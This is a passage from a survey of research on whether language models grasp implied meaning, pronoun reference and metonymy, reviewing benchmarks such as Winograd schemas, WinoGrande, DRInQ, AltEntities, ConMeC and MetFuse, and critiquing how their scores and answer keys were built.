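The researchers compared models with four kinds of training. Base models had only learned to predict the next word. BlenderBot had extra training on conversations. T0 and Flan-T5 had extra training on standard language tasks, with one written instruction for each whole dataset. Several models from OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had extra training on examples that each came with their own instruction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, averaged over six wordings of the task. A dash means the main results give no figure. The researchers also tried written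 reasoning on two families of base models, but it didn't help.

| | Extra training | No examples | Five examples | Five examples and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 57.7 | 68.7 | – |
| Cohere base model | none | 58.5 | 65.1 | – |
| BlenderBot | conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 | – |
| Flan-T5 | one instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 61.7 | – |
| Cohere Command | one instruction per example | 60.2 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
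| text-davinci-001 | one instruction per example | 72.3 | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | one instruction per example | 71.2 | 79.7 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4 | one instruction per example | 81.8 | 82.0 | 86.5 |

The worked examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the format. Cohere Command rose from 60.2% to 72.8% after a single example, which is unlikely to have taught it to understand hints. When the researchers gave Cohere Command and text-davinci-001 examples with random yes and no labels, they did just as well as with correct labels.

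Asking models to write out their reasoning lowered text-davinci-001's score by about seven points but brought GPT-4 level with the average person. In one item that GPT-4 had failed in all six wordings, someone asks if there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it". The implied answer is yes, but models may have kept getting this wrong because "can't" suggests "no". When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it inferred that a bus must exist but might be unreliable, and it answered correctly in five of the six wordings.

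Some replies take much more knowledge of the situation to understand than others. If you ask a guest whether she knows all the people at a party and she answers "Some", you can infer "no" without knowing anything about the party, because "some" nearly always suggests "not all". If you invite her to stay for a nightcap and she answers "I've gotta get up early", you need to know that late drinking makes early rising unpleasant. Ruis and colleagues found that both models and people did worse on replies of the second kind. GPT-4 and Cohere Command were about equally good at those, and GPT-4, the best model, got most of its lead from replies like "Some", which depend least on the situation.

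### Why the kind of training mattered

The clearest comparison in the table is between Cohere's two models, because Command is the base model with extra training on individual instructions. With five examples in the prompt, Command scored ten points higher. Ruis and colleagues suspect that the variety of the instructions explains the gain, since every training example is in effect a new task. They couldn't test this directly because OpenAI and Cohere keep the details of their training secret. BlenderBot's poor score suggests that practice at conversation is not enough, although it was also a far smaller model than Cohere's.

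The extra training may have taught models something new, because following varied instructions requires working out what people want from what they write. Or the base models may already have learned from ordinary text how hints work, and the extra training made them use that knowledge when someone asked a question. Some base models improved with size, which favours the second explanation. Ruis and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that GPT-3 would match people at 642 billion parameters and Cohere Command at 125 billion. Such a long extrapolation gives only a rough estimate.

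A later study, *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), followed models through successive stages of training. It found that instruction tuning mainly improved their ability to look past the literal words to the speaker's goal. Tuning on people's preferences between answers improved this ability further and made models more sensitive to social roles and politeness.

### Literal and distractor readings

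A yes-or-no test misses much of what a reply can convey. Ruis and colleagues give the example of someone who asks to use a stapler and hears "Here's the key to my office". The reply means yes, but it also implies that the stapler is in the office and that the office is locked. Tests that offer several readings of a reply can check more of its meaning, and a model's wrong choices show what kind of mistake it makes.

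*Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests models' grasp of implied meaning with 200 dialogues from *My Own Swordsman*, a Chinese sitcom set in a Ming dynasty inn. In one scene, Wei complains about her parents and lets slip that she sneaked out of the house. When Xiaoguo picks up on this, Wei claims she meant that she had skated out, because the capital is covered in ice. Her excuse is a pun, since one Chinese character can mean both "sneak" and "skate". The correct reading is that she is trying to cover up her mistake. The literal reading is that she skated from home, and one of the two distractors is that she left because she was afraid of the cold.

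GPT-4 chose the intended reading 94.0% of the time, and ten students who answered 32 of the questions averaged 93.1%. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-3.5 scored 55.0% and CausalLM, a small open model, 78.5%. But when the researchers asked models to explain the lines in their own words, people rated CausalLM's explanations less reasonable on average (2.33) than GPT-3.5's (3.17) or GPT-4's (4.24). A model can evidently pick the right reading from a list much more often than it can produce one, perhaps because the correct option often sounds the most like an explanation.

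*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts the same sentence in two situations, whereas the Chinese test uses each line in only one. If Younghee asks her husband about the weather and he answers "It's nice outside", he is giving her information. If he has been lying on the sofa all day and she says the same words to him, she is suggesting that they go out. Models had to choose the speaker's purpose from four options, including the one that would be right in the other situation.

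| | Direct meaning (%) | Implied meaning (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4 | 84.7 | 58.1 | 71.4 |
| Mistral-medium | 87.5 | 45.8 | 66.7 |

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 had almost the same overall score, but GPT-4 tended strongly towards literal readings. It did better than people when the speaker meant the sentence literally. It would have scored far below Claude on a test made up only of hints and far above it on a test without them.

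The answer key isn't always convincing, though. In one item, an employee tells people queuing outside a restaurant that "It's sold out". The keyed answer is that this is a suggestion to eat elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models took it as information, so the key is probably wrong.

### Looking for the broken maxim

None of these scores shows how a model gets from the words to the meaning. Grice's account suggests finding the maxim that the speaker broke and then asking why they broke it. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (July 2026) turned this procedure into a program in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*. In one of their stories, you ask Betsy how your friend Alex did at a talent show. If she answers "Alex sang a song", she gives too little information, which suggests that the performance was dull. If she answers "Danny's performance was excellent", her reply is irrelevant,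 and she probably doesn't want to talk about Alex's.

The program first asks a language model to check the reply against a list of assumptions based on the maxims, such as that the answer is relevant. Among the assumptions that the reply seems to break, it selects the one with the highest score on

plausibility(u, a) = log [ P(a | u) / P(a) ]

where u is the reply, a is the broken assumption and P is the probability that a language model assigns. The score is high if the reply makes the assumption much more likely to be the broken one than it would be otherwise. The model then proposes four interpretations that would explain the violation. Finally, the program matches each of them to one of the answer options and picks the option with the most matches.

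On average, three language models found the intended meaning more often with the program than with a single prompt. The gain came from GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, while GPT-4o did no better with the program.

The maxims contributed less than the researchers had hoped. When they replaced the maxims with nonsense, such as whether the reply was relevant to building a house, or removed them altogether, the program kept roughly 70% of its gain, measured in log odds. The step that checked for violations also flagged almost every maxim as violated in almost every reply, whereas people flagged far fewer. Most of the benefit apparently came from proposing several interpretations before choosing one.

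Tsvilodub and colleagues tentatively suggest that a listener may need only a good supply of interpretations that suit the context, without checking maxims first. Similarly, models in the Chinese study did about equally well whichever maxim the speaker had broken. If this is right, step 2 in the gloves example is optional, and understanding the speaker depends mainly on step 4.

### Failing to infer or declining to answer

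A model may also work out what a speaker meant and then not commit to it. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of this when they gave psychological tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. In one test, the hinting task, a short story ends with a hint and the reader has to explain what the speaker means and wants done. GPT-4 did better than people, GPT-3.5 about as well and LLaMA2 worse. The researchers also wrote new hints to check for memorization, and the models found these no harder than the published ones.

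GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas test, however. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no, since a friend who knew probably wouldn't have said it. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful to Jill, but usually answered that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew.

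The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer that Lisa didn't know, thought of several possibilities without being able to rank them, or known the most likely answer but been too cautious to give it. To test these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. Its original answer was strictly correct, because the story doesn't rule out that Lisa knew.

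LLaMA2 had the opposite problem. It had beaten people on the original test with a nearly perfect score, but the right answer to the key question was always "no", so a model that always assumed the speaker didn't know would also have scored perfectly. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories with three endings. In one story, Amanda goes to a school reunion and meets Michael, a classmate who used to be awkward and write poetry. She either complains to him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry, asks him where the bar is, or asks "Do you still write poetry?" The first ending suggests that she doesn't recognise him, and the last suggests that she does.

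People and GPT-4 changed their answers to suit the ending. LLaMA2 answered much the same whether Amanda asked about the bar or about his poetry, and for every version, including the one about the bar, it reported that somebody had said something offensive. Its near-perfect score had come from response bias, while GPT-4 had made the correct inference despite its low score.

### Who kissed whom

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a wrong answer to much plainer questions. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) wrote 40 such questions for *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. In one, Steve hugged Molly and "Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The names and verbs don't favour either answer by association, so a reader has to track who did what to whom.

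Dentella and colleagues asked seven models each question six times, requesting a one-word answer in half of the trials. As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 83%, and the next best, Llama 2 and Falcon, scored 66%. The 400 people who answered the same questions were right about 90% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language, but they based this partly on averaging GPT-4 with much weaker systems.

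Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, argue that the study overestimated people and underestimated models. They repeated it with 120 new participants. Those who saw the statements and question together scored 85.2%, and those who saw the question only after the statements had disappeared scored 73.0%. Rakshit and colleagues think the lower figure better measures ordinary comprehension, because people normally take in language once, in order. But the higher figure seems the fairer comparison for language models, because they always have the whole text available. GPT-4 scored close to 85.2%, while the other models from the original study scored well below it.

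The two teams also disagree about whether the original paper's human score included two very easy attention checks. The reply says it did, and that this is why the score was higher, while the original paper describes the checks as excluded. The difference matters little because the checks made up only about 5% of the trials. Even if everyone passed them, including them would raise 85.2% by less than a point.

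The reply is stronger on what the original study counted as an error. In 40% of the questions, the verb describes something people usually do together, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. If Molly kissed Donna, many readers will suppose that Donna kissed her back, and people did make more "errors" on these items, as did the two weakest models, Google's Bard and Gemini. The expected answer, "no", isn't strictly correct either, since the text doesn't rule out a kiss it doesn't mention. It follows only if the reader assumes that the writer has reported every kiss, which is a Quantity implicature. The test therefore relies on that implicature while counting another, that the kiss was mutual, as an error.

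Rakshit and colleagues then asked 350 people to mark the models' 840 longer answers. Where at least 80% of the judges agreed, they overturned 191 of the original "wrong" marks and 54 of the "right" ones. These changes would raise the models' average on those answers by about 16 points. One of the answers marked wrong was a Falcon reply that Molly had indeed laughed at Andrew, which was what the key required.

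Llama 2 also did better when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", as the gloves study had done. The right answer was more probable on every item. In December 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 answered all 40 questions correctly. The questions were already public, so memorization may have helped, but these newer models no longer score below people on this test.

### Newer models

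GPT-5 does less well at judging what someone means by a question. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests this by keeping the question the same and changing the situation. If a father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is gaming, he is telling her to stop playing. If a panicked student asks a classmate the same question, she is implying that she hasn't done her own. Each item offers five readings, most of which would be right in some other situation, so having learned what a question usually means is of little help.

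On a set of 400 difficult items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%, against 88% for people. GPT-4o also scored 62%, although its score is given as 76% in the paper's introduction. Asking the larger models to explain their answers made little difference.

The gap of more than 20 points comes partly from how Arai and Ren built the test. They kept an item only if at least four of five people agreed on its reading, and counted that reading as correct, so the average person could hardly score below 80%. They also chose many of the difficult items because people read them differently from how GPT-4o, which wrote the situations, had intended.

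The errors are still informative, because models often read too much into a question. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but one model took it as a remark that the younger sibling couldn't cope. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake in the Korean test, taking too many hints literally.

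Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when a speaker cancels an implicature. They write G(b | c, u) for how strongly the people in a conversation share the belief b after someone says u in the context c. The remark u implies b if

G(b | c, u) > G(not b | c, u)

and a further remark u′ cancels the implicature if

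G(b | c, u, u′) < G(b | c, u)

In the gloves example, b is the claim that the speaker left no prints, and u′ is the admission about the safe. The researchers estimated G from the probabilities that a model gave to "True" and "False" when asked about b. Of their 271 items, 50 come from transcripts of real conversations, and the others include implicatures from newspaper articles and invented exchanges.

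The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on replies with "some" and on the newspaper items. On the real conversations, models struggled to do better than chance. They also had trouble there with cancellations, in which a speaker implies something and later says something that undoes the implication. People followed these easily. For example, one speaker mentions living close to a golf course, implying that the family plays there, but later adds that the house is taking up their time.

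Some of the low scores on real conversations may reflect caution rather than failed inference. Living near a golf course is fairly weak evidence of playing golf, and a model could infer that a claim is possible but still answer "False" because it is unproven, much as GPT-4 did with Jill's curtains. The human participants could express a mild suspicion more easily because they rated how likely each implied belief was on a seven-point scale.

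Models' correct answers need checking too. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the context or the remark from the prompt, the models often still accepted the implied belief. In those cases the models must have relied on what is usually true, as a person might guess that a burglar left no fingerprints without hearing about gloves.

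## Working out what a phrase refers to

Pronouns leave less for the listener to fill in than hints do, but for a time researchers expected them to be the better test of understanding. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed using them in place of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They objected, among other things, that the Turing test let programs evade questions with wordplay. In a contest based on it, programs produced puns, jokes and clever asides but hardly ever a clear answer, and the judges had only five minutes to get past them.

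### One word that changes the answer

Their best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", where "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. They called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who published one in 1972. In his example, town councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. The styrofoam table in Schlangen's example comes from the same collection.

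A program taking the test gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue that the two sentences share, such as the order of the nouns, points to the same answer in both and is therefore wrong in one of them. The changed word could still reveal the answer, so Levesque and colleagues tried to choose words that don't do so by themselves. They rejected a pair in which women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" in one sentence and "carcinogenic" in the other, since only the women could be pregnant. In a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus, they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

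They concluded that anyone who does better than guessing must work out what is going on. In the trophy example, that means building a small situation model of an object, a container and a failed attempt to put the object inside. They thought a program that explicitly stored common-sense knowledge was the most likely to succeed. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it", although they thought using statistics alone went against the spirit of the test.

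### How programs beat the test

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in 2016. Its qualifying round, meant to precede a round of Winograd schemas, used 60 pronoun problems from books, newspapers and magazines. The best of six programs got 58% right. According to NYU's web page for the test, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, nobody won a prize and there was no second round.

Three years later, language models had beaten the test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened, and its co-authors include Davis and Morgenstern, who helped create the challenge. The table combines scores from that survey with some from *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a larger set of the same name. Scores are percentages correct on 273 of the original sentences and on the larger set.

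| | Original sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |
| Trinh and Le's language models, 2018 | 63.7 | 50.9 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 70.7 | – |
| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande, 2019 | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| People | 92.1 to 96.5 | 94.0 |

Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn, giving "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big", and picked the sentence to which a language model assigned the higher probability. The same method can be applied to other sentences and to phrases other than pronouns.

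The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this. In an email to Davis in February 2011, he warned that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding.

Simple associations account for some of the success. A 2018 study found that 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%, could be solved from common word patterns. In one, a tree crashes through a roof during a storm and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs, not trees, so a program can ignore the storm. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. Reaching 90% takes more than these associations, though a language model may have learned subtler ones that people wouldn't notice.

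Contamination is another possible explanation. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites counts that found 58.2% of the original sentences in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and about 30% in another collection, The Pile. Many of the sentences are famous because so many papers about the test quote them.

### Forty thousand new sentences

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether programs had acquired common sense or were relying on quirks of the original set. They paid crowd workers to write new pairs and had other workers check them, and about 53,000 sentences passed.

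Then they removed the sentences that were too easy for a machine. They used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and trained 64 simple classifiers to predict the right answer from those numbers. In each round they removed up to 500 of the sentences that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right, and they stopped when few such sentences remained. The filtered set has 12,282 sentences. In a rejected pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. Matching "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored" gives the right answer both times, so pairing the sentences does not prevent this shortcut.

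One could object that knowing animals play with things they find exciting is itself common sense. Kocijan and colleagues admit that shortcuts are often hard to distinguish from common-sense knowledge.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered set, against 94.0% for people. To test whether local associations were enough, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained another copy on only the words around the blank, such as "because the ___ is too large". That copy scored 50.0%, which is chance, so RoBERTa needed the rest of the sentence. Even with full sentences, RoBERTa was at chance after training on 160 problems and needed about 41,000 to reach 79.1%, whereas an adult reader needs no practice. The filter also makes the difference between RoBERTa and people look larger, because it removed the problems that a program based on RoBERTa could solve easily.

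WinoGrande did not stay difficult for much longer than the original. A system based on Google's T5 soon scored about 91%. Kocijan and colleagues also found many faulty items, including one that describes covering round tables with square tablecloths and then asks which of the two was square. By their count, 56% of the filtered sentences had lost their partner. Without the partner, a model can get the answer right by using a clue that both sentences would have shared.

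### Rewording the sentences

If a model works out what a phrase refers to by representing the situation, rewording the sentence should make little difference. Gevers and colleagues reworded the 1,267 sentences in WinoGrande's validation set so that the blank to be filled came at the end, and all ten open models they tested, released between 2022 and 2024, did worse. The accuracy of the best model, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, fell from 78% to 70%. On a sample of 100 of the original Winograd sentences, its accuracy fell from 88% to 66%.

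Scores fell more on the famous sentences, as one would expect if the models had memorized some of them. But memorization can't explain the whole pattern. The Pythia models also did worse on reworded WinoGrande validation sentences, though their training data, which is public, contains none of the originals.

A change in scoring may explain part of the drop. For the original sentences, the researchers put each candidate into the gap and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed. The reworded sentences end with the gap, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. This puts long or rare words at a disadvantage, whatever the sentence describes. Scores on this benchmark are evidently sensitive to such choices. Google reported 83.7% for its 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and Gevers and colleagues measured 66% for the same model before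 any rewording, though the two tests may have used different parts of WinoGrande.

A drop in accuracy after rewording is also weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, because the model may just be inconsistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that on other question sets, models often fail the original wording and then answer the paraphrase correctly. Inconsistency is still evidence against the idea that a model builds the same situation model from both versions, but it doesn't show that the model has seen the answer before.

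### What the designers concluded

Davis and Morgenstern, writing with co-authors, conceded that their test was easy for people and easy to score, as they had intended, but did not adequately test common-sense reasoning. They said their main mistake was to assume that if people use common sense to resolve a pronoun, a machine must too. They also regretted that a multiple-choice format lets a system score well without being good at what the test is meant to measure.

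Kocijan and colleagues had considered asking for explanations, which might have kept the test useful for longer. When researchers later tried this, models that picked the right noun often couldn't pick the right reason for it. But Kocijan and colleagues suspect that if they had required explanations, they would now be writing about how hard explanations are to score. The disputes over PaLM's jokes and the broken puns suggest they are right.

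Their argument about what a score can prove still holds, but their claim that the systems of their day showed little evidence of consistent common-sense reasoning doesn't carry over to the models of 2026, because it rested on nonsensical answers that models gave until about 2022. They also conceded that a language model that solves Winograd schemas would probably solve new ones on subjects missing from the collection. A system that could do so would have learned something general about how sentences describe events, even if it fell short of common sense. The defeat of the test also doesn't show that models merely match patterns, although some people took it to.

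### The green cake

A pronoun in a Winograd schema has only two possible referents, both named in the sentence. Descriptions can be harder to resolve, because they may rely on a fact that nobody has mentioned. Hosseini, Radlinski and colleagues studied this in *Resolving Indirect Referring Expressions for Entity Selection* (2022), using questions like "Should we make a Simnel cake or a Pandan cake?" A natural answer is "let's make the green one", which identifies a cake only for a listener who knows that pandan, a leaf used in cooking, turns a cake green.

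They collected such answers with a cartoon in which Alice asks her friend Bob which of two things he means, and a crowd worker fills in Bob's reply without naming either. The things were books, recipes and songs with Wikipedia articles. Workers first read background on both, or for songs followed a search link and listened, and then wrote three to five replies. For books and recipes they could not go back to the text, because workers in a trial that allowed it had copied out details that nobody would mention to a friend.

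The resulting collection, AltEntities, has 42,529 replies to 6,247 questions. Some replies describe the thing the speaker wants, such as "comes from Azerbaijan". Others rule out the alternative, such as "Isn't the Easter one", which rules out Simnel cake. About a fifth of the replies about books began with "not the".

Hosseini and colleagues trained several models to choose between the two items and varied how much information the models received about each item. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by the best model, a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters. Guessing scores 50%.

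| Information supplied | Books | Recipes | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 55.7 | 62.0 | 58.1 |
| Names and Wikipedia's fact box | 78.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 |
| Fact box and Wikipedia text that the workers had not been shown | 83.4 | 86.8 | 82.3 |
| The text that the workers had read | 95.1 | 92.6 | – |

The third row is the one the researchers call realistic, and it gives their headline figure of 82% to 87%. An assistant in a real conversation would have some information about the two cakes, but not exactly the facts its user has in mind. (For songs, the workers had no set text, so the model received the whole Wikipedia article.)

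The change from the top row to the bottom is more informative than any one row. On the same replies about books, the same model went from little better than guessing to 95% as the researchers supplied more facts. When it had only the names, it struggled mostly because it didn't know the books. When it had the workers' own text, it could often find the answer by choosing the article with words similar to the reply. Workers rarely copied the text exactly, but "the book about Vietnam war" overlaps a good deal with an article about a Vietnamese double agent. So neither end of the table shows much about whether the model could follow a conversation.

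The errors support this reading. Hosseini and colleagues examined 40 wrong choices for each subject. In 47% of those about books and 42% of those about songs, the reply shared no words with the information supplied, so the model couldn't have chosen by matching words. In some of the other errors, the model failed to draw a simple conclusion. It didn't connect clams with "the one with seafood in sauce", and it couldn't pick the more recent of two books from their publication dates. In roughly a quarter of the errors, the reply itself was faulty, usually because it fitted both items. These faulty replies account for about four of the 13 to 18 points that the model lost in the realistic setting.

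The model also did worse when the alternatives were similar. It was right 92.5% of the time with two recipes chosen at random, but 81.6% of the time when they were of the same type or from the same country. "The one with seafood" doesn't help a listener choose between two clam dishes. The listener has to keep both in mind and look for a difference between them, which is the part of the task closest to modelling a situation.

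T5 dates from 2019, and current models know far more about cakes and books, so they would presumably do much better when given only the names. That would suggest a richer world model, but it would not show how well they represent the particular exchange between Alice and Bob.

### The ham sandwich and the loud omelet

The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg made the ham sandwich that wants his bill the standard example of metonymy. A listener can get from the sandwich to the customer like this:

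1. Notice that a sandwich can't want anything, so the waiter must mean something else, probably a person.
2. Look for people in the scene who have some connection with the sandwich. One ordered it, another made it and a third carried it to the table.
3. Choose the one who would want a bill.

Step 1 requires only knowledge of words, since "wants" needs a subject that can want. Steps 2 and 3 depend on the restaurant. At a cookery contest, a judge who complains that the ham sandwich forgot to wash his hands means the contestant who made it. The same phrase picks out a different person because the speaker and the occasion have changed. Researchers can look for an intermediate step of this kind in a language model's activations.

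Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, used such sentences to argue that language models do not understand language. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (Saba, 2024) defines understanding as building a mental picture of the state of affairs a text describes, which is very close to the definition of a situation model. Saba gave a model a short text and asked it about the text's contents, for instance by having it list the people and things involved and the relations between them.

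In one text, a waiter says that the loud omelet wants a beer. Saba reports that the model took "loud omelet" literally, when it meant the loud person eating the omelet. In another, someone describes a taxi as friendly, and the model didn't attribute the friendliness to the driver. In a third, someone borrowed a copy of *The New York Times*, and the newspaper had endorsed Joe Biden. The model treated the borrowed copy as the endorser.

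The model may have made this error because it was asked for a list of entities and relations, not because it thought that an omelet could order a drink, which would be a striking failure. A person filling in such a list in a hurry might also copy "omelet" and "wants" from the sentence. Asking "Who wants a beer?" would have been a better test. Saba's complaint that a model named Australia, the country, as the winner of a soccer match against Canada is weak for the same reason. Sports reporters also write that Australia won, though they know that a team did.

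Some of his other judgments about English are doubtful. One text says that John knows Maria, who is a talented dancer, and the model concluded that John knows a dancer. Saba marks this wrong because John may not know that she dances. Most speakers would accept it, since you can know a dancer without knowing that she is one. Saba also objects to a model calling a watch a generous gift, on the grounds that only the giver can be generous, but "a generous gift" is ordinary English.

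The larger problem is that Saba shows a series of failures but gives no score, so a reader can't tell how often the model got such sentences right or whether it would have repeated a mistake. The examples show that a model from mid-2024 could give literal-minded answers when asked in this way. The general conclusion in his subtitle would need much more evidence.

### Six thousand sentences from Wikipedia

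Systematic tests of metonymy use different sentences from Saba's, but they report which models were tested and count both successes and failures. The largest for ordinary nouns is *ConMeC* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2025), which contains 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with one noun marked. Two annotators judged whether each marked noun was used metonymically. In "The desk called the school police", for example, the desk is the staff at the front desk. The annotators agreed well and classed 1,715 of the nouns as metonymic and 4,285 as literal, so a program that always answered "literal" would be right 71.4% of the time.

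Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, scored 71.5% when asked directly whether the noun was metonymic. It scored 78.1% when prompted to decide first what kind of thing the noun names, such as a place or a container, and then whether the sentence used it for another kind of thing. GPT-4o scored 82.6% with the same prompt. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, scored 86.6% after training on part of the collection, but it did much worse on a kind of metonymy left out of its training. Its F1 score on nouns that name a container and mean the contents was 28.3 without training on such nouns and 65.5 with it.

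GPT-4o found only 59.7% of the metonymic nouns, but the task requires a linguist's judgment as well as an understanding of the sentences. Ghosh and Jiang count "dish" as metonymic when it means food, although most people would call that one of the word's ordinary meanings. They do the same with a description of a man as one of the most cited social scientists, since strictly people cite his work. A reader could call both uses literal and still understand both sentences perfectly.

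The models had the most trouble when a noun stood for something the object produces, such as the flute's sound in "first heard the Native American flute", or for the object's owner or user. The prompt could not help much with these nouns because they don't belong to any one category.

Adding the sentences before and after the target lowered Llama's score from 78.0% to 74.5%. Extra context should help a reader who is building up a scene, or at least do no harm. The most likely explanation is that interpreting these metonymies hardly requires a scene. A cheering stadium means the crowd in nearly any story, so one sentence is enough and the others are a distraction.

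### Newsrooms, stadiums and verbs

Llama 3.1 and some newer models appear to do far better on a later test from *MetFuse* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026). To build it, a small Llama model rewrote literal sentences from Wikipedia in three ways. A sentence about a reporter might become one about a newsroom (metonymy), keep the reporter but gain a more dramatic verb (metaphor), or combine the two, as in "The newsroom butchered you in that interview". Annotators checked the results, and the final collection has 1,000 sets of four sentences.

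Four models then had to judge whether a noun was metonymic, with the literal sentences as negative examples. The table gives their F1 scores. A model that always answered "metonymic" would score 66.7.

| | Metonymy alone | Metonymy with a metaphorical verb |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9 | 94.7 |

GPT-OSS, OpenAI's small open model, is a little better than its score suggests. It was usually right when it called a noun metonymic, but it missed about half of the metonymic nouns.

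All four did slightly better when the sentence also had a metaphorical verb, and people rated the metonymy as more obvious in those sentences. Ghosh and Jiang suggest that a verb like "butchered" needs a subject who could do the butchering, so the reader has to go from the newsroom to the journalists. In terms of the ham sandwich example, the verb makes step 1 easier.

The high scores on *MetFuse* are probably due in large part to how the researchers built the test. They chose literal sentences whose subject is a person and replaced that person with a place, an institution or a thing. A program could therefore get almost every item right by checking whether the noun names a person, without reading the rest of the sentence. This method doesn't work on *ConMeC*, where the same noun can be literal in one sentence and metonymic in another. Llama 3.1 found 95.8% of the metonymic nouns in *MetFuse*,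 but only 70.6% in *ConMeC* with a two-step prompt. Gemini's 93.9 therefore doesn't prove that models got much better at metonymy between 2024 and 2026.

### How much of the scene a phrase needs

Both tests cover only step 1. A model has to detect that the writer didn't mean the newsroom itself, but it never has to work out whom the writer did mean, which is the important question for a test of situation modelling.

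Some pronouns are harder to resolve than others. The form of a sentence often shows whom a pronoun refers to, sometimes against common sense. In an example from Kocijan and colleagues, Margaret Thatcher admires Hillary Clinton, and George W. Bush "absolutely worships her". Readers take "her" to be Clinton, although Thatcher was a much more plausible idol for Bush. Winograd schemas remove most such clues, so resolving them takes some grasp of events, but the reader only has to choose between two candidates mentioned in the text. "They" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home" is harder because the sentence doesn't mention the staff, and the reader has to infer them, much as with the sandwich and the customer.

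When someone refers to one of two cakes as "the green one", working out which they mean mainly tests knowledge of the cakes. A listener who knows what both look like needs very little idea of who is talking or why, and without that knowledge, following the conversation well isn't enough.

Metonymy can test a situation model best when a speaker makes it up for the occasion, because the link between the thing named and the person meant may exist only in the scene. "Australia" for a team and "the stadium" for a crowd are so common that a model can learn them as extra meanings of the words. Even "the ham sandwich" now has a stock explanation, that it means the customer who ordered it. A good test would make that explanation wrong, as the altered riddles did with the cowboy's horse.

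Suppose a woman orders an omelet and her husband orders soup. Neither likes the food, so they swap plates, and the husband starts to sing while eating the omelet. When the waiter tells the barman that the loud omelet wants a beer, he means the husband. A model that relies on the stock explanation, that waiters refer to customers by what they ordered, should pick the woman. In a second version, the woman keeps her omelet and sings, and the waiter's same words refer to her.

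## What happens inside the model

A model could answer the omelet story correctly without keeping track of the plates. In both versions the person with the omelet is also the one who sings, so the model could pick the right person by linking "loud" with singing. A third version in which both people sing would remove that shortcut but might leave others, so a correct answer alone would still not show how the model reached it.

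The smallest version of GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the milk to" with "John". In 2022 Wang and colleagues worked out how it does this, and *Week 8*, a page of notes for a Northeastern course by the computer scientist David Bau, summarises their findings. GPT-2 uses 26 attention heads, which are parts of the network that copy information from one word to another. Some detect that "Mary" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. The milk and the store play no part in this account, yet someone who saw only the answer could easily have credited GPT-2 with a small situation model.

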